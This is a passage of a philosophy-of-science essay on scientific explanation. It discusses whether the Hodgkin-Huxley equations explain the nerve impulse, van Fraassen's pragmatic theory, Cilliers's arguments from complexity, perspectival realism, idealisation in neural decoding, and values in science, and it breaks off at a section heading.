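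Hodgkin and Huxley had reason to be careful, because they had already rejected one mechanism that fitted some of the data. They began their experiments with the idea that sodium crosses the membrane attached to a negatively charged carrier molecule. The currents they calculated from this idea agreed reasonably well with those they measured 0.2 milliseconds after a sudden change in voltage. But the carriers would have had to move before any sodium came in, and the experiments did not show the large outward current that this movement should have produced.

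They did, however, claim to have explained the impulse by the changes in conductance. In the next paragraph they wrote that fairly simple changes in permeability, of the kind they had measured, are "a sufficient explanation of the wide range of phenomena" that their calculations reproduced. They did not claim to have explained the changes in conductance themselves.

### Craver's grades of explanation

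Craver (2006), in *When mechanistic models explain*, argues that the equations on their own do not explain the impulse. For Craver, explaining what a system does requires describing its mechanism, meaning the parts and activities whose organisation produces the behaviour. Accounts can fall short of this in several ways:

| Grade | What the account provides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Phenomenal model | The behaviour, with nothing about what produces it | Balmer's formula for the light that hydrogen emits |
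| How-possibly model | Parts that could produce the behaviour, without good evidence that they exist | Hodgkin and Huxley's charged particles |
| Mechanism sketch | Some of the real parts and activities, with gaps | Ions crossing a membrane whose conductances change for unknown reasons |
| Adequate mechanistic explanation | The real parts, activities and organisation, in as much detail as the question requires | Ion channels that open and close as the voltage changes |

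Balmer's formula gives the wavelengths of hydrogen's spectral lines as 364.56 × k²/(k² − 4) nanometres, where k is a whole number above 2. For k = 3 it gives 656 nanometres, the wavelength of a red line that hydrogen emits. But the formula doesn't explain why hydrogen emits light at that wavelength.

The grades combine two scales, how complete an account is and how well the evidence supports it. A how-possibly model can be detailed, and a sketch can have good evidence for the parts it includes. Craver warns that words such as "activate" and "encode" can hide the gaps in a sketch, because they name an activity without specifying how it happens.

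Craver argues that these grades matter in practice because people who know a mechanism can work out what will happen when conditions change, including when the usual pattern breaks down. He illustrates this with experiments in which Daniel Povinelli gave chimpanzees a clear tube with a peanut inside and a trap in the bottom. Three of the seven learned to avoid the trap by inserting a stick at the end furthest from the peanut. When Povinelli turned the tube over, so that the trap was on top and harmless, they kept using the far end. They seem to have learned the rule without learning why it worked.

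Craver also argues that equations do not show which quantities are causes. As with the flagpole and its shadow, you can calculate a pendulum's period from its length or its length from its period, but only the length is a cause. Craver accepts that Hodgkin and Huxley knew much more than they put into the equations, including that ions carry the currents, and that this knowledge gave them a partial explanation, or sketch. In his view, only the discovery of the molecular mechanisms turned the sketch into an explanation.

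### What later work found in the membrane

The conductances change because proteins in the membrane, called ion channels, open and close. Each type has a pore that lets particular ions through. Biophysicists were slow to accept this. Craver quotes Bertil Hille, who helped develop the idea, recalling that prominent scientists at annual meetings between 1965 and 1973 would ask anyone who used the word "channel" to declare first that it implied nothing about mechanism.

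The doubts faded as independent methods gave consistent results. Researchers isolated the channel proteins, worked out their sequences, altered them by mutation and blocked them with drugs. *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?* (Levy, 2014) describes recordings of single sodium channels that Sigworth and Neher published in 1980. The current through one channel jumped between levels, apparently at random, but the sum of several hundred recordings was a smooth curve like the current across a whole membrane.

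Hodgkin and Huxley's guesses about particles turned out to be partly right. The potassium channel has four subunits that change shape when it opens, which matches the fourth power, but they do not travel across the membrane as the particles would. The sodium channel also has four, although m³ suggests three. A separate part of the sodium channel shuts off the current, but it does not respond to voltage in the way the equations imply. Craver regards the matches as luck. That is plausible for the exact powers, because Hodgkin and Huxley chose them for fit and convenience, but less plausible for the separate process that shuts off the sodium current, because they had measured it in its own experiments.

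### The mapping requirement

Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, turned this view into a general test of whether a model in neuroscience explains a phenomenon or only redescribes it. A model passes only if its variables correspond to parts, activities or properties of the mechanism, and the mathematical dependencies between the variables correspond to causal relations between those parts.

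The test for whether a model explains can be quite weak. Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, quotes a paper in which Kaplan asks only that at least one variable in the model correspond to a part of the mechanism and at least one dependency to a causal relation. The Hodgkin-Huxley model passes easily. The sodium current in the equation corresponds to a real flow of sodium ions, and the voltage-clamp experiments showed that changing the voltage changes the conductance. Yet Levy notes that Kaplan and Craver treat it as an established example of a model that predicts without explaining. Their claim would be better supported if they made it only about the gating variables, which did not correspond to anything anyone could identify in 1952.

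A model can correspond to a mechanism before anyone knows that it does. The equation for n did not change when biologists found the four subunits, so if n corresponds to them now, it did in 1952 too. Later evidence does not make an explanation correct, as Hempel and Oppenheim held, but it can give people grounds for accepting one. Hodgkin and Huxley lacked those grounds for their particles. Some of the disagreement about whether they "had" an explanation comes from confusing whether an explanation is correct with whether anyone has grounds for accepting it.

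### Laws and causes

The philosopher Marcel Weber attributes the model's explanatory power mainly to physics. According to Levy, Weber first used the model to defend a version of Hempel's view that explanations rely on laws, and later moved closer to a causal view while still emphasising physical laws. The main law here is Ohm's law, by which a current equals a conductance multiplied by a driving voltage. At rest, the potassium conductance is about 0.4 and the driving voltage is 12 mV, which gives a current of about 5 microamperes per square centimetre. When the driving voltage is 44 mV and the conductance is 11.4, the current is about 500. Weber concedes that Hodgkin and Huxley arrived at the conductance equations by fitting curves, but holds that the rest of the model explains.

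The model shows how changes in conductance produce an impulse, but physical laws alone do not explain the impulse. A damaged axon that cannot fire still obeys Ohm's law. It differs from a healthy axon in how its conductances respond to voltage, which is the part of the model that Weber concedes.

Pence (2017), in *Potential Controversies*, thinks Weber concedes too much. Pence distinguishes fitting an arbitrary curve to data from estimating unknown quantities in a system whose causal structure one has already proposed. Hodgkin and Huxley did the second, since they had a picture of gates in mind and used the data to estimate how many particles there were and how fast they moved. Pence adds that they used causal language freely, writing for example that the entry of sodium "causes the rising phase" of the impulse. Craver's point about the pendulum was that an equation alone does not show which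 quantity is the cause. This answers it, because Hodgkin and Huxley described the causes in the text alongside their equation.

Pence's best evidence is an experiment from 1973. If separate processes turn the sodium current on and shut it off, it should be possible to remove one and leave the other. Clay Armstrong, Francisco Bezanilla and Eduardo Rojas put enzymes inside squid axons and selectively destroyed the shut-off process. They also reported that their results did not entirely agree with the Hodgkin-Huxley equations. Pence argues that if the equations can be wrong about the effect of an intervention, they must imply something about causes. This is a good argument against the philosopher Jim Bogen, who held that the equations are neither true nor false. It is weaker against Craver, who could reply that a causal claim about how a process depends on voltage does not explain the process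 itself.

### Does more detail explain more?

Kaplan holds that if a model passes the mapping test, adding relevant detail about the mechanism improves the explanation. The detail has to be relevant, since even Craver says that an ideally complete description would be "utterly unilluminating to human beings". The dispute is over whether leaving out real parts of a mechanism can ever improve an explanation, rather than just make it easier to follow.

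Levy argues that a model can explain the data even if it leaves out how each channel works. Levy separates the question of what makes an individual channel open from the question of how thousands of channels, opening and closing at random, produce a smooth and predictable impulse. Answering the second question requires knowing only that each channel is either open or closed, and that its chance of being open depends on the voltage and not on what neighbouring channels are doing. Suppose that a patch of membrane has 10,000 potassium channels and that n is 0.75. Each channel is open with probability 0.75⁴, or about 0.32, so about 3,160 are open at any moment. Random variation typically changes that number by only about 47, or 1.5%, and the total would be just as steady if the channels had a different shape. For Levy, this makes the model an abstraction, which leaves out details because they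 make no difference to the answer, rather than a sketch, which has gaps that someone ought to fill.

The aggregation argument is sound, but it is less clear that Hodgkin and Huxley had established its premises. Levy acknowledges that they never set out this picture explicitly. Levy credits them with ruling out carriers, but they wrote that they had excluded only one detailed version of the carrier idea. They had also found that warming the axon makes the sodium conductance rise much faster but hardly changes its maximum. This fits the idea that gates move faster when warm, but does not prove it. The single-channel recordings of 1980 were much stronger evidence and, as Levy says, did not depend on knowing the structure of a channel.

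Ross makes the case for abstraction with a different model. In 1948 Hodgkin found that some crab neurons fire very slowly when an experimenter injects a weak current and speed up smoothly as the current increases. Physiologists call these class I neurons, and they call neurons class II if they start firing at a fairly high rate that then changes little. Researchers have since found class I neurons in many animals, with very different channels. There are more than 100 kinds of potassium channel alone, and a single neuron typically has over a dozen kinds of channel.

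Ross asks why such different neurons fire in the same way. In 1986 Bard Ermentrout and Nancy Kopell proved that all models in which firing begins through a particular type of transition can be converted into one simple equation:

dθ/dt = (1 − cos θ) + (1 + cos θ) r

The angle θ is the neuron's position on a circle, one trip around the circle is one impulse, and r is the input. θ comes to rest if r is negative and keeps going round if r is positive. When r is 0.01, θ moves at a speed of 0.02 as it passes θ = 0, where it would rest if r were 0, and at a speed of 2 on the opposite side of the circle, where the impulse occurs. The neuron therefore spends most of its time near θ = 0. A full trip takes π/√r time units, or about 31 when r is 0.01 and about 16 when r is 0.04. The firing rate approaches zero as r does, which is why class I neurons can fire so slowly.

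Neither θ nor r corresponds to a part of the neuron, so the equation fails Kaplan and Craver's test. Ross argues that the equation still helps explain what the neurons have in common, because the proof shows which differences between them do not matter. Adding the channels of one neuron would make the model useless for this purpose, since the others have different channels. Ross accepts that without the proof, the equation might be only a description.

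Ross quotes Kaplan and Craver's response to arguments of this kind, which is that finding a similar pattern in other systems "does nothing to explain the phenomenon we wanted to explain". This is true if the phenomenon is the firing of one rat neuron, but Ross is asking about the pattern. A better objection is that the proof applies only to models that already have the right type of transition. It does not explain why so many real neurons have that type, and the explanation probably does involve their channels.

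### A disagreement about neurons or about questions?

Singam and Saraswat (2025), in *Is the Hodgkin-Huxley Model an Incomplete Explanation of the Action Potential?*, defend the view that the model is incomplete. They argue that causes and mechanisms both explain because knowing them allows people to control particular events, so anyone who accepts the causal reading should agree with Craver. They say abstract features do not give this control but are useful for other things, such as simulations and artificial devices. They add that Hodgkin, Huxley and their predecessors were looking for molecular mechanisms and counted only those as explanatory.

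The last claim is hard to reconcile with the "sufficient explanation" that Hodgkin and Huxley said they had given. The argument about control is better, but it supports abstraction more than Singam and Saraswat allow. Tetrodotoxin, the pufferfish poison, blocks sodium channels. Anyone can set gNa to zero in the 1952 equations and predict that the poison will stop the impulse, and Levy's picture implies that a dose which blocks half the channels will halve the sodium conductance. Neither prediction requires knowing the structure of a channel. A chemist designing a drug to block only one type of sodium channel would need to know that structure, and the equations would be little help.

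Everyone in this debate accepts that changes in conductance produce the impulse and that Hodgkin and Huxley did not know what produced those changes. Pence concludes that people mean two things by "the action potential". One is the rise and fall in voltage that physiologists had studied since the nineteenth century, which the model explains. The other is the whole molecular process, which the model only sketches. On this reading, Pence and those who call the model incomplete can both be right, since calling it incomplete is a much weaker criticism than saying it is not an explanation.

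Most of the dispute is therefore about which question an explanation of the impulse should answer, but some of it would remain even if everyone agreed on the question. Kaplan and Craver regard a pattern across many neurons as a collection of separate things to explain, each with its own mechanism, while Ross regards the pattern as something to explain in its own right. Full molecular accounts of a crab neuron and a rat neuron would explain why each fires slowly when the current is weak. Someone who had both accounts would still have to work out which details were responsible for the similarity and which to leave out.

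## Can a complex system have one complete account?

Much of the dispute about the Hodgkin-Huxley equations came from people asking different questions about the same nerve impulse. If explanations always depend on questions, a complex system might have many correct explanations and no single complete one. Bas van Fraassen built a theory of explanation on this dependence. Paul Cilliers reached a similar conclusion by reasoning from the nature of complex systems.

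Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. The words of a question do not settle what someone is asking, because a why-question has three parts:

Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩

- P is the topic, the statement for which the questioner wants a reason.
- X is the contrast class, a set of alternatives that includes the topic. The questioner assumes that only the topic is true.
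- R is the relevance relation, which determines what sort of thing counts as a reason.

Suppose someone at a power station asks why a conductor is warped. They may want to know why this conductor warped and another did not, or why it warped instead of keeping its shape. They may also want different kinds of reason, such as the events that led to the warping, the magnetic field that made it possible, or the function that the bend serves. For van Fraassen, an answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A", where P is the fact to be explained, X is the set containing P and its alternatives, and A is the reason given. In his account, "because" means only that A is relevant to P and its alternatives in the way the question calls for.

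The traffic experiment in Nagoya shows how a change of contrast can change the right answer, even when the topic stays the same and the question still asks for a cause. The topic here is the jam that formed in a session with 30 cars. If someone asks why a jam formed in that session and not in the one with 25 cars, the answer is that the ring was more crowded. If someone asks why a jam formed in that session and not on the first day, crowding can't be the answer, because as many as 40 cars shared the ring on the first day. If the researchers were right about that day, the answer is that its drivers were far more cautious.

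Sometimes changing the contrast in a question leaves it with no answer. *The Pragmatics of explanation* (Cani, 2016) discusses van Fraassen's example of paresis, a disease that a small share of people with untreated syphilis develop. If John has paresis and his brothers do not, we can explain the difference by saying that only John had syphilis. This does not explain why John has paresis when other people with untreated syphilis do not. Van Fraassen thinks people should reject this second question because accepted medical knowledge implies that it has no answer.

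That seems hasty, because doctors who know of no difference between John and the other patients cannot conclude that there is none. Cani gives a historical example of the same problem. Newton's contemporaries wanted to know the cause of gravity, but as his theory succeeded, physicists gradually came to regard the question as illegitimate. Einstein later gave it an answer of sorts, in terms of the curvature of space and time. Van Fraassen's theory describes well why people stop asking a question, but it does not establish whether they were right to stop.

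Van Fraassen is less confident about how to tell good answers from bad ones. He suggests asking how probable the answer is, how strongly it favours the topic over the alternatives, and whether another answer makes it irrelevant. In one of his examples, a university admits a smaller share of its female applicants than of its male applicants. Janet's application fails, and it looks as though her being a woman helps to explain this. But each department admits men and women at about the same rate, and women apply more often to departments that admit few people. Janet applied to study history, so:

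P(rejected | history and woman) = P(rejected | history)

Once we know her department, her sex makes no difference to the probability of rejection. Her choice of department therefore explains the rejection better than her sex does, whoever is asking.

### Can anything explain anything?

Kitcher and Salmon (1987), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, argue that van Fraassen faces a dilemma. Unless he restricts the relevance relation, anything can count as an explanation. If he does restrict it, he has to accept that theories can have an objective virtue besides fitting what people observe, which he denies.

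The argument that anything goes is short. Take any two true statements, such as A, "mayonnaise is an emulsion", and B, "the ring in Nagoya was 314 m around". Let the contrast class contain only B and its denial. Then define a relation that holds between A and this topic and contrast class, and between nothing else:

X = {B, not-B}
R = {⟨A, ⟨B, X⟩⟩}

A is true and bears the relevance relation R to the topic, so the ring was 314 m around because mayonnaise is an emulsion. In a less artificial example, if the relevance relation is astral influence, a correct description of the planets' positions explains why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963.

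Cani replies that a question arises only against a background of accepted knowledge, and that the relevance relation must come from the scientific theories in that background. Contemporary science accepts neither astral influence nor any link between mayonnaise and running tracks for cars, so it excludes both examples. Cani adds that among people who accepted astrology, astral influence could readily count as an explanation.

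This reply blocks the absurd examples, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it reduces a scientific explanation to whatever uses current science and a relation that current science approves. That doesn't help when scientists accept a model but disagree about whether it is an explanation, as they did with the Hodgkin-Huxley equations. The reply also makes the astrologer's explanation correct as long as astrologers decide what counts as science. It is more natural to say that the explanation was never correct, because the planets had no bearing on the events it was supposed to explain.

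Van Fraassen's main evidence that relevance depends on context is a story about a tower. A guest at a French country house complains that the shadow of a tower spoils the terrace at teatime. The owner, a chevalier, says that he built it 175 feet tall because Marie Antoinette would have been 175 years old that year, and that its height determines the length of its shadow. That night a maid gives the guest a different explanation. She says the chevalier had killed a woman he loved and had vowed that at every sunset the tower's shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love, so he built the tower tall enough for its shadow to reach. Van Fraassen suggests that in the maid's account, the shadow explains the height of the tower.

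Kitcher and Salmon object that the chevalier's wish for a long shadow, not the shadow, explains the tower's height. They are right, since he had the wish before the tower cast any shadow. Cani concedes that the story does not solve the original flagpole problem, but thinks that van Fraassen has replaced it with a better one. Even so, the two accounts of the tower conflict over what the chevalier was thinking in 1930, so a change in the guest's interests would not make both true.

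The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two ways in which explanation might depend on people's interests. Interests affect what someone wants explained, which every theory of explanation can accept. They might also affect whether one thing explains another once the question is fully specified, which would be much more surprising. Van Fraassen's examples support only the first kind of dependence. They are also compatible with one complete account, since people with different questions could look up different parts of the same causal history.

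### Cilliers's argument from complexity

Cilliers (2005), in *Complexity, Deconstruction and Relativism*, argues that nobody could produce such an account of a complex system. The argument runs roughly as follows:

- Complex systems are open, so to understand one fully we would have to understand its whole environment, which is also complex.
- A model has to be simpler than the system, or it would just repeat the system. It therefore leaves something out.
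- What the model leaves out interacts nonlinearly with what it keeps, so nobody can predict how much the omission matters.
- People are finite and cannot step outside the complexity of the world, so there is no "framework for frameworks" that would tell them which framework to use.
- Knowledge of a complex system is therefore always provisional, and always depends on a framework that someone chose.

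Cilliers also concludes that the choice of a framework is an ethical matter, which is a further claim about values.

According to *The boundary problem* (2023), which takes cities as its case, researchers who study a system formally have to draw a boundary that excludes any outside influence essential to how the system works. They treat the system as closed, as experimenters do when they seal off a laboratory. The researchers in Nagoya closed theirs physically by using a ring with no junctions. Real motorways are open, but we can still learn something about them from the result, because jams can form without anything from outside the road. A closed model of an open system may miss something important, but we don't have to understand the whole environment before we can understand anything.

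Cilliers replies that in a richly connected system, every part is only a few steps from the environment, so the boundary is "folded in" and it is hard to say what is inside. He compares a boundary to an eardrum, which separates the inner from the outer ear but exists to let sound through. The comparison partly weakens his reply, because physiologists can measure which influences an eardrum transmits and which it blocks.

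All models leave things out, but this matters only when the omissions affect the answer to the question being asked. Cilliers argues in *Knowledge, Complexity, and Understanding* that complexity is incompressible, so no perfect representation of a complex system is simpler than the system itself. A perfect representation of a falling stone would also have to include every molecule in it, but Galileo's law gives the distance the stone falls without describing any of them.

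Nonlinearity does most of the work in the argument, because it is supposed to make the effects of omissions unpredictable. A standard equation for the size of an insect population shows what it can and cannot do:

next year's population = r × x × (1 − x)

Here x is this year's population as a fraction of the largest possible one, and r sets how fast the insects reproduce. The equation is nonlinear because it multiplies x by itself. Suppose a survey misses some insects, so a model starts from the wrong number. If r is 2.5, the mistake disappears within ten years, because populations that start at 0.2 and 0.3 both settle at 0.6. If r is 4, populations that start at 0.200 and 0.201 reach about 0.15 and 0.99 after ten years, so the mistake ruins the forecast.

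The effects of an omission in a nonlinear system may be enormous or may vanish. Anyone who knows the system's equation can work out which to expect, but nobody has such an equation for a city or an economy. Cilliers reasonably warns that we never know whether we have taken enough into account in such systems, because we do not know where they end. Researchers can still collect evidence about this by putting back a factor they had left out and checking whether the answer changes.

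People can compare two frameworks even though there may well be no neutral position from which to rank them all. Someone who thinks that every traffic jam needs a seed can agree with a physicist that a ring with no obstructions is a fair test, and the test in Nagoya favoured the physicist. Cilliers accepts that some such comparisons are possible. The tribute in Theory, Culture & Society quotes his remark that "the world speaks back", and he says that the choice of a framework need not be arbitrary.

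### From "incomplete" to "relative"

Cilliers writes that the knowledge we gain from a description is always relative to its perspective, because any description can take only a limited number of characteristics into account. This reason supports one meaning of "relative" but not another.

A description is relative in a weak sense if it covers only some of the facts, and in a strong sense if it is true from one perspective and false from another. Leaving things out makes a description relative only in the weak sense. A tram map leaves out the streets, and a street map may leave out the trams, but the order of the stops is the same whichever map someone uses.

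The choice of a critical speed for traffic waves changes how quickly the waves appear to spread. It is not an example of the strong sense, though, because the result is true for everybody once the critical speed is stated. An analyst who prefers 5 miles per hour has no reason to deny the result for 30 miles per hour.

Nonlinear interactions also mean that an omission can make a claim false. The claim that evenly spaced traffic breaks down above 0.09 cars per metre was false on the first day in Nagoya because it leaves out how people drive. People can correct this error from any perspective by adding a condition about the drivers. Cilliers's premises therefore show that our knowledge of complex systems is partial and may be mistaken, but not that its truth depends on a point of view.

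Cilliers sometimes claims only this. In *Knowledge, Complexity, and Understanding*, he calls the difficulties practical rather than metaphysical, and he accepts that there are facts independent of any observer, although they "do not have their meaning written on their faces". Elsewhere he claims that we cannot systematically separate what the world is like from how we understand it. This claim is much stronger, and the argument about omissions does not establish it. If the facts are independent of us, partial accounts of a system could in principle fit together like maps of one city, even if nobody could ever collect them all.

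### Relativism, contradiction and vagueness

Critics of Cilliers have said that if every account is provisional, anything goes. Cilliers answers that admitting the limits of knowledge does not make every account acceptable. If it did, every qualified claim would be relativistic, and the only alternative would be arrogance. He calls the relativist "a disappointed foundationalist", someone who gives up on knowledge because it lacks an absolute guarantee. This is a good answer to the charge in its general form, since one incomplete account can still be better than another.

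Van der Merwe (2021), in *On Paul Cilliers' approach to complexity*, points out that Cilliers thought artificial neural networks represent complex systems better than models that consist of explicit rules. A network has no central controller that can fail, and it can often cope with contradictory information that would stop a system of rules. But if there is no exclusive model of a complex system, it is hard to see how one kind can be the best. Cilliers could answer that networks are best by current standards. Van der Merwe replies that, by the same reasoning, evolutionary theory would be better than creationism only by current standards.

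This reply goes too far. A provisional theory can have much better evidence than its rival, and that evidence does not become a matter of fashion because someone may later improve on the theory. Cilliers was also more careful about networks than the objection implies. In a 2001 article, he concludes that networks face the same limitations as all models of complexity. In *Knowledge, Complexity, and Understanding*, he adds that it becomes hard to work out what is going on in large networks. But the objection is partly right. Cilliers says that some descriptions give "more interesting results than others", and interest is a poor standard for choosing between them because a false theory can be very interesting. He needed to say that some models are more accurate or answer a question better, and his premises allowed him to say so.

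Another charge is that the position contradicts itself. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas had accused the French philosopher Jacques Derrida, on whom Cilliers drew heavily, of using reason to argue against reason. Similarly, "we can never know a complex system completely" sounds like the kind of absolute statement about complex systems that the position rules out. Cilliers responds that testing whether what a person says contradicts how they say it is not much use, because the test passes boasts and fails modest claims. The boast "When I am rational I will always be right" contains no such contradiction. The modest claim "perhaps some sentences are not perfectly clear" is in trouble, he thinks, because the sentence itself is perfectly clear.

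The example doesn't work, because a clear sentence can truthfully say that some other sentences are unclear. Cilliers could have defended himself more simply. Saying that nobody can know a complex system completely doesn't give a complete account of any complex system, so there is no contradiction. His claim that we cannot make "purely objective and final claims about our complex world" is harder to defend, because it looks like a final claim of that kind. He could treat it as provisional too. Instead he accepts that some tension of this kind is unavoidable, and van der Merwe fairly objects that someone who welcomes contradictions has trouble ruling anything out.

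The last charge is that modest claims are vague. Cilliers admits that a good deal of postmodern writing is "vague chatter" in borrowed terms, but denies that modesty requires it. People can make clear and testable claims about complex systems as long as they acknowledge the limits of those claims. For example, the critical density for the ring in Nagoya is a precise figure that applies to certain drivers on a certain track. But the example also shows that Cilliers's advice is too general. The figure is useful because the researchers reported the conditions in which it held and a day when it failed. A road authority could not have learned where to expect trouble from a general reminder that all models have limits.

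### Compact laws for complex systems

Cilliers distinguishes his own critical view of complexity from a mathematical one. In the dissertation *The Problem of Complexity*, Preiser (2012) calls the critical view "general" complexity and the mathematical view "restricted" complexity. Researchers who hold the restricted view expect to find the laws of a complex system if they work hard enough. On the general view, Preiser argues, even our knowledge of complexity is still a reduction of it.

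The philosopher Lee McIntyre, whom Cilliers quotes at length, gives a reason to side with the mathematicians. McIntyre holds that systems are complex only under a description, so a different description might reveal simpler regularities, and that the job of science is to look for one. Cilliers finds the argument useful but objects that it treats descriptions as mere instruments, which invites the charge of relativism. This objection fails because any regularity that a new description reveals was there before anyone described it.

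Mathematicians have found regularities of this kind. In the insect equation, the population settles at a single level when r is a little below 3. Above 3 it alternates between two levels, and as r rises further it cycles among four levels from about 3.449, eight from about 3.544 and sixteen from about 3.564. The gaps between these values are 0.449, 0.095 and 0.020, so each gap is between four and five times as large as the next. In the 1970s the physicist Mitchell Feigenbaum found that this ratio approaches 4.669 for a large family of equations that have little in common except a single smooth hump. Although an equation with one variable is not a complex system, experimenters later measured roughly the same ratio in heated liquids, which contain an enormous number of molecules.

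Ermentrout and Kopell's one-variable equation for slow-firing neurons is another example. The two mathematicians worked out the effect of leaving out a neuron's ion channels, for slow firing and for models with the right type of transition. Cilliers's argument implies that nobody can foresee this effect.

These laws describe patterns. A farmer cannot use Feigenbaum's ratio to predict how many insects will appear next summer, and when r is 4, even someone who knows the equation exactly cannot forecast far ahead without an impossibly accurate count. Cilliers accepts that formal models are worth developing and that complex systems have robust structure, but he underestimates how much we can learn from such models about what they leave out. But McIntyre does not guarantee that a simpler description exists in any given case. There may be none for the history of a particular city, and the only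 way to find out is to look for one.

### Truth from a perspective

Successful scientific models of the same thing sometimes conflict, unlike a tram map and a street map of the same city. Engineers treat water as a continuous fluid to calculate how it flows through a pipe, while chemists treat it as separate molecules to calculate how a drop of ink spreads through it. Water cannot be both, so the two models cannot simply be parts of one complete account.

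Perspectival realists try to preserve the idea that science discovers truths without requiring one account to contain them all. The philosopher Ronald Giere defended a version of this view in 2006 by comparing science with colour vision. A strawberry looks red to most people because of the light it reflects and the receptors in their eyes. An animal with different receptors sees it differently, and neither the people nor the animal is mistaken. Giere thought that theories and instruments work similarly. In his view, scientists can say what the world is like according to a well-tested theory, but not what it is like independently of any perspective.

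Critics worried that this view leaves no reality for the perspectives to describe. If every fact holds only from some point of view, it is unclear what makes one point of view better than another. Michela Massimi, who developed perspectival realism further in a 2022 book, tries to avoid this consequence. She argues that scientists always represent the world from a particular historical and cultural situation, but that people in other situations can reach the same reality. A claim that scientists make from one perspective has to stand up to assessment from others.

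Massimi's version is easier to defend, as the strawberry example shows. Redness may depend on the human eye, but it is a fact that strawberries look red to most people in daylight, and a colour-blind physicist could establish this with a survey and a light meter. The two models of water are compatible in the same way. Chemists and engineers can both accept the fact that water consists of molecules and the fact that in a pipe it behaves very nearly as a continuous fluid would.

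Some conflicts between models are harder to resolve. Physicists have modelled the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid, whose particles constantly interact with their neighbours, and also as a set of shells in which each particle moves almost independently. Each model explains results that the other explains poorly. A physicist who uses both can reasonably believe that each captures something real about the nucleus without accepting all its assumptions. This is sensible while the science is unfinished, but it does not show that a unified theory is impossible.

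### Understanding through idealisation

The model of water as a continuous fluid is an idealisation, meaning that its users know it is false but use it anyway. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta studies idealisation in neuroscience, where the gap between a model and its object is especially large. In *Making Things Simple, Making Simple Things*, she asks whether all theories of the brain must be false or deficient, since none can represent the full complexity of a neural system.

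Angela Potochnik and Catherine Elgin answer that idealisations often give people understanding that a literally true account would not. Potochnik also argues that understanding, not truth, is the central aim of science. *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience* (Chirimuuta, 2018) supports this kind of view with the history of devices that use brain activity to move a cursor or a robotic arm.

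For almost three decades, researchers decoded activity in the brain's motor cortex with a simple method from 1986, the population vector algorithm. It assumes that each neuron has a preferred direction of movement, and that its firing rate varies with the cosine of the angle between that direction and the intended one. The algorithm represents each neuron as an arrow along its preferred direction. The arrow's length is the difference between the neuron's firing rate and its average, and the arrow points backwards if the rate is below average. The sum of the arrows gives the estimated direction of movement.

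Suppose that someone wants to move a cursor to the right and upwards, at 30 degrees to the horizontal, and that electrodes record four neurons:

| Preferred direction | Firing relative to average | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Right | cos 30° = 0.87 | 0.87 to the right |
| Up | cos 60° = 0.50 | 0.50 up |
| Left | cos 150° = −0.87 | 0.87 to the right |
| Down | cos 120° = −0.50 | 0.50 up |

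The arrows add up to 1.73 to the right and 1 up, which gives the correct angle of 30 degrees. But the method also assumes that preferred directions are evenly distributed, and neuroscientists now think they are not. If the electrodes record two neurons that prefer right and two that prefer left, but only one each for up and down, the sum is 3.46 to the right and 1 up, and the estimated angle is only 16 degrees.

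Chirimuuta reports that this bias clearly harms reconstructions of past movements from recordings. When the device works in real time, however, the brain compensates. In the example above, a person who saw the cursor go too low could correct it by aiming at about 49 degrees. The algorithm worked well partly because its user corrected its mistakes, so its success is weak evidence that its assumptions were close to the truth.

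The algorithm is nevertheless easy to understand. The philosopher Henk de Regt counts a theory as intelligible if scientists can see roughly what follows from it without exact calculations. Anyone who has followed the arrows can see that extra neurons on the horizontal axis will flatten the estimate. Artificial neural networks now predict the relationship between brain activity and movement much more accurately, but even the people who build them cannot see how a change would affect the result without calculating it. Chirimuuta concludes that researchers now have to trade accurate prediction against understanding.

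Whether a false model can provide understanding depends on what its users understand. For Strevens, understanding requires a correct explanation, and the algorithm's account of the motor cortex is not entirely correct. Neuroscientists still disagree about what the neurons there represent, if they represent anything. But people who use the algorithm grasp some truths, such as that the firing of these neurons varies with the direction of movement, and that many unreliable signals can combine into a useful one. They also know which of its assumptions are false and what errors they cause. Idealisation therefore seems to help people understand by making some truths easier to grasp. This conclusion is weaker than the claim that truth is not the aim.

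Some philosophers draw a more radical conclusion, which they call haptic realism after the sense of touch. On this view, scientists know the brain only as it responds to their equipment and simplifications, and which details count as relevant depends on their practical aims. Aims do affect which details researchers look for. An engineer who wants a cursor to move smoothly can ignore the uneven distribution of preferred directions, but a physiologist who wants to reconstruct an animal's past movements has to account for it. Their aims don't change how the directions are distributed, though, or how large the error will be if they assume the wrong distribution.

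## Do values enter every account, and do they make it less objective?

An engineer and a physiologist can study the same neurons with different aims and still agree on every fact about them. But many philosophers think values affect not only what scientists attend to but also which claims they accept. If so, two scientists with the same evidence could reach different conclusions because they care about different things, which seems incompatible with objectivity.

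*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) defends the principle that moral and political values should play no part in justifying scientific findings. The ideal permits epistemic values, such as accuracy and explanatory power, which concern how good a theory is as knowledge. Betz gives two reasons for it. In a democracy, legitimate institutions should choose society's goals, rather than a handful of experts. People also lose some control over their own lives if the findings they rely on contain someone else's moral assumptions.

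### Where values can enter

Values could affect the study of traffic jams at five points:

- **Topic.** Researchers study jams because people dislike sitting in them.
- **Concepts.** Someone has to decide what counts as a jam.
- **Method.** Researchers have to keep drivers safe, and they also have to decide which possible errors to guard against.
- **Standard of evidence.** Someone has to decide how much evidence is enough.
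- **Use.** A road authority has to decide what to do about the findings.

*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) follows the philosopher Helen Longino in listing three widely accepted roles for moral and political values in science. They help people choose problems, decide how to use results, and rule out unethical methods. For example, a toxicologist must not poison people to find out how much of a chemical is safe, however informative the experiment would be.

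The German sociologist Max Weber explained why values can guide the choice of a topic without damaging objectivity. He distinguished relevance to values from judgements of value. Traffic jams are relevant to people's values because they waste time, and this is a good reason to study them. "The city should charge drivers to enter the centre" is a judgement of value. Weber thought that researchers need relevance to values to choose what to study, because the world contains far too much to study all of it. But whether jams form above a certain density of cars does not depend on the researcher's values.

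The serious disputes are about concepts, about the choices of method that affect which errors researchers make, and about the standard of evidence.

### The cost of being wrong

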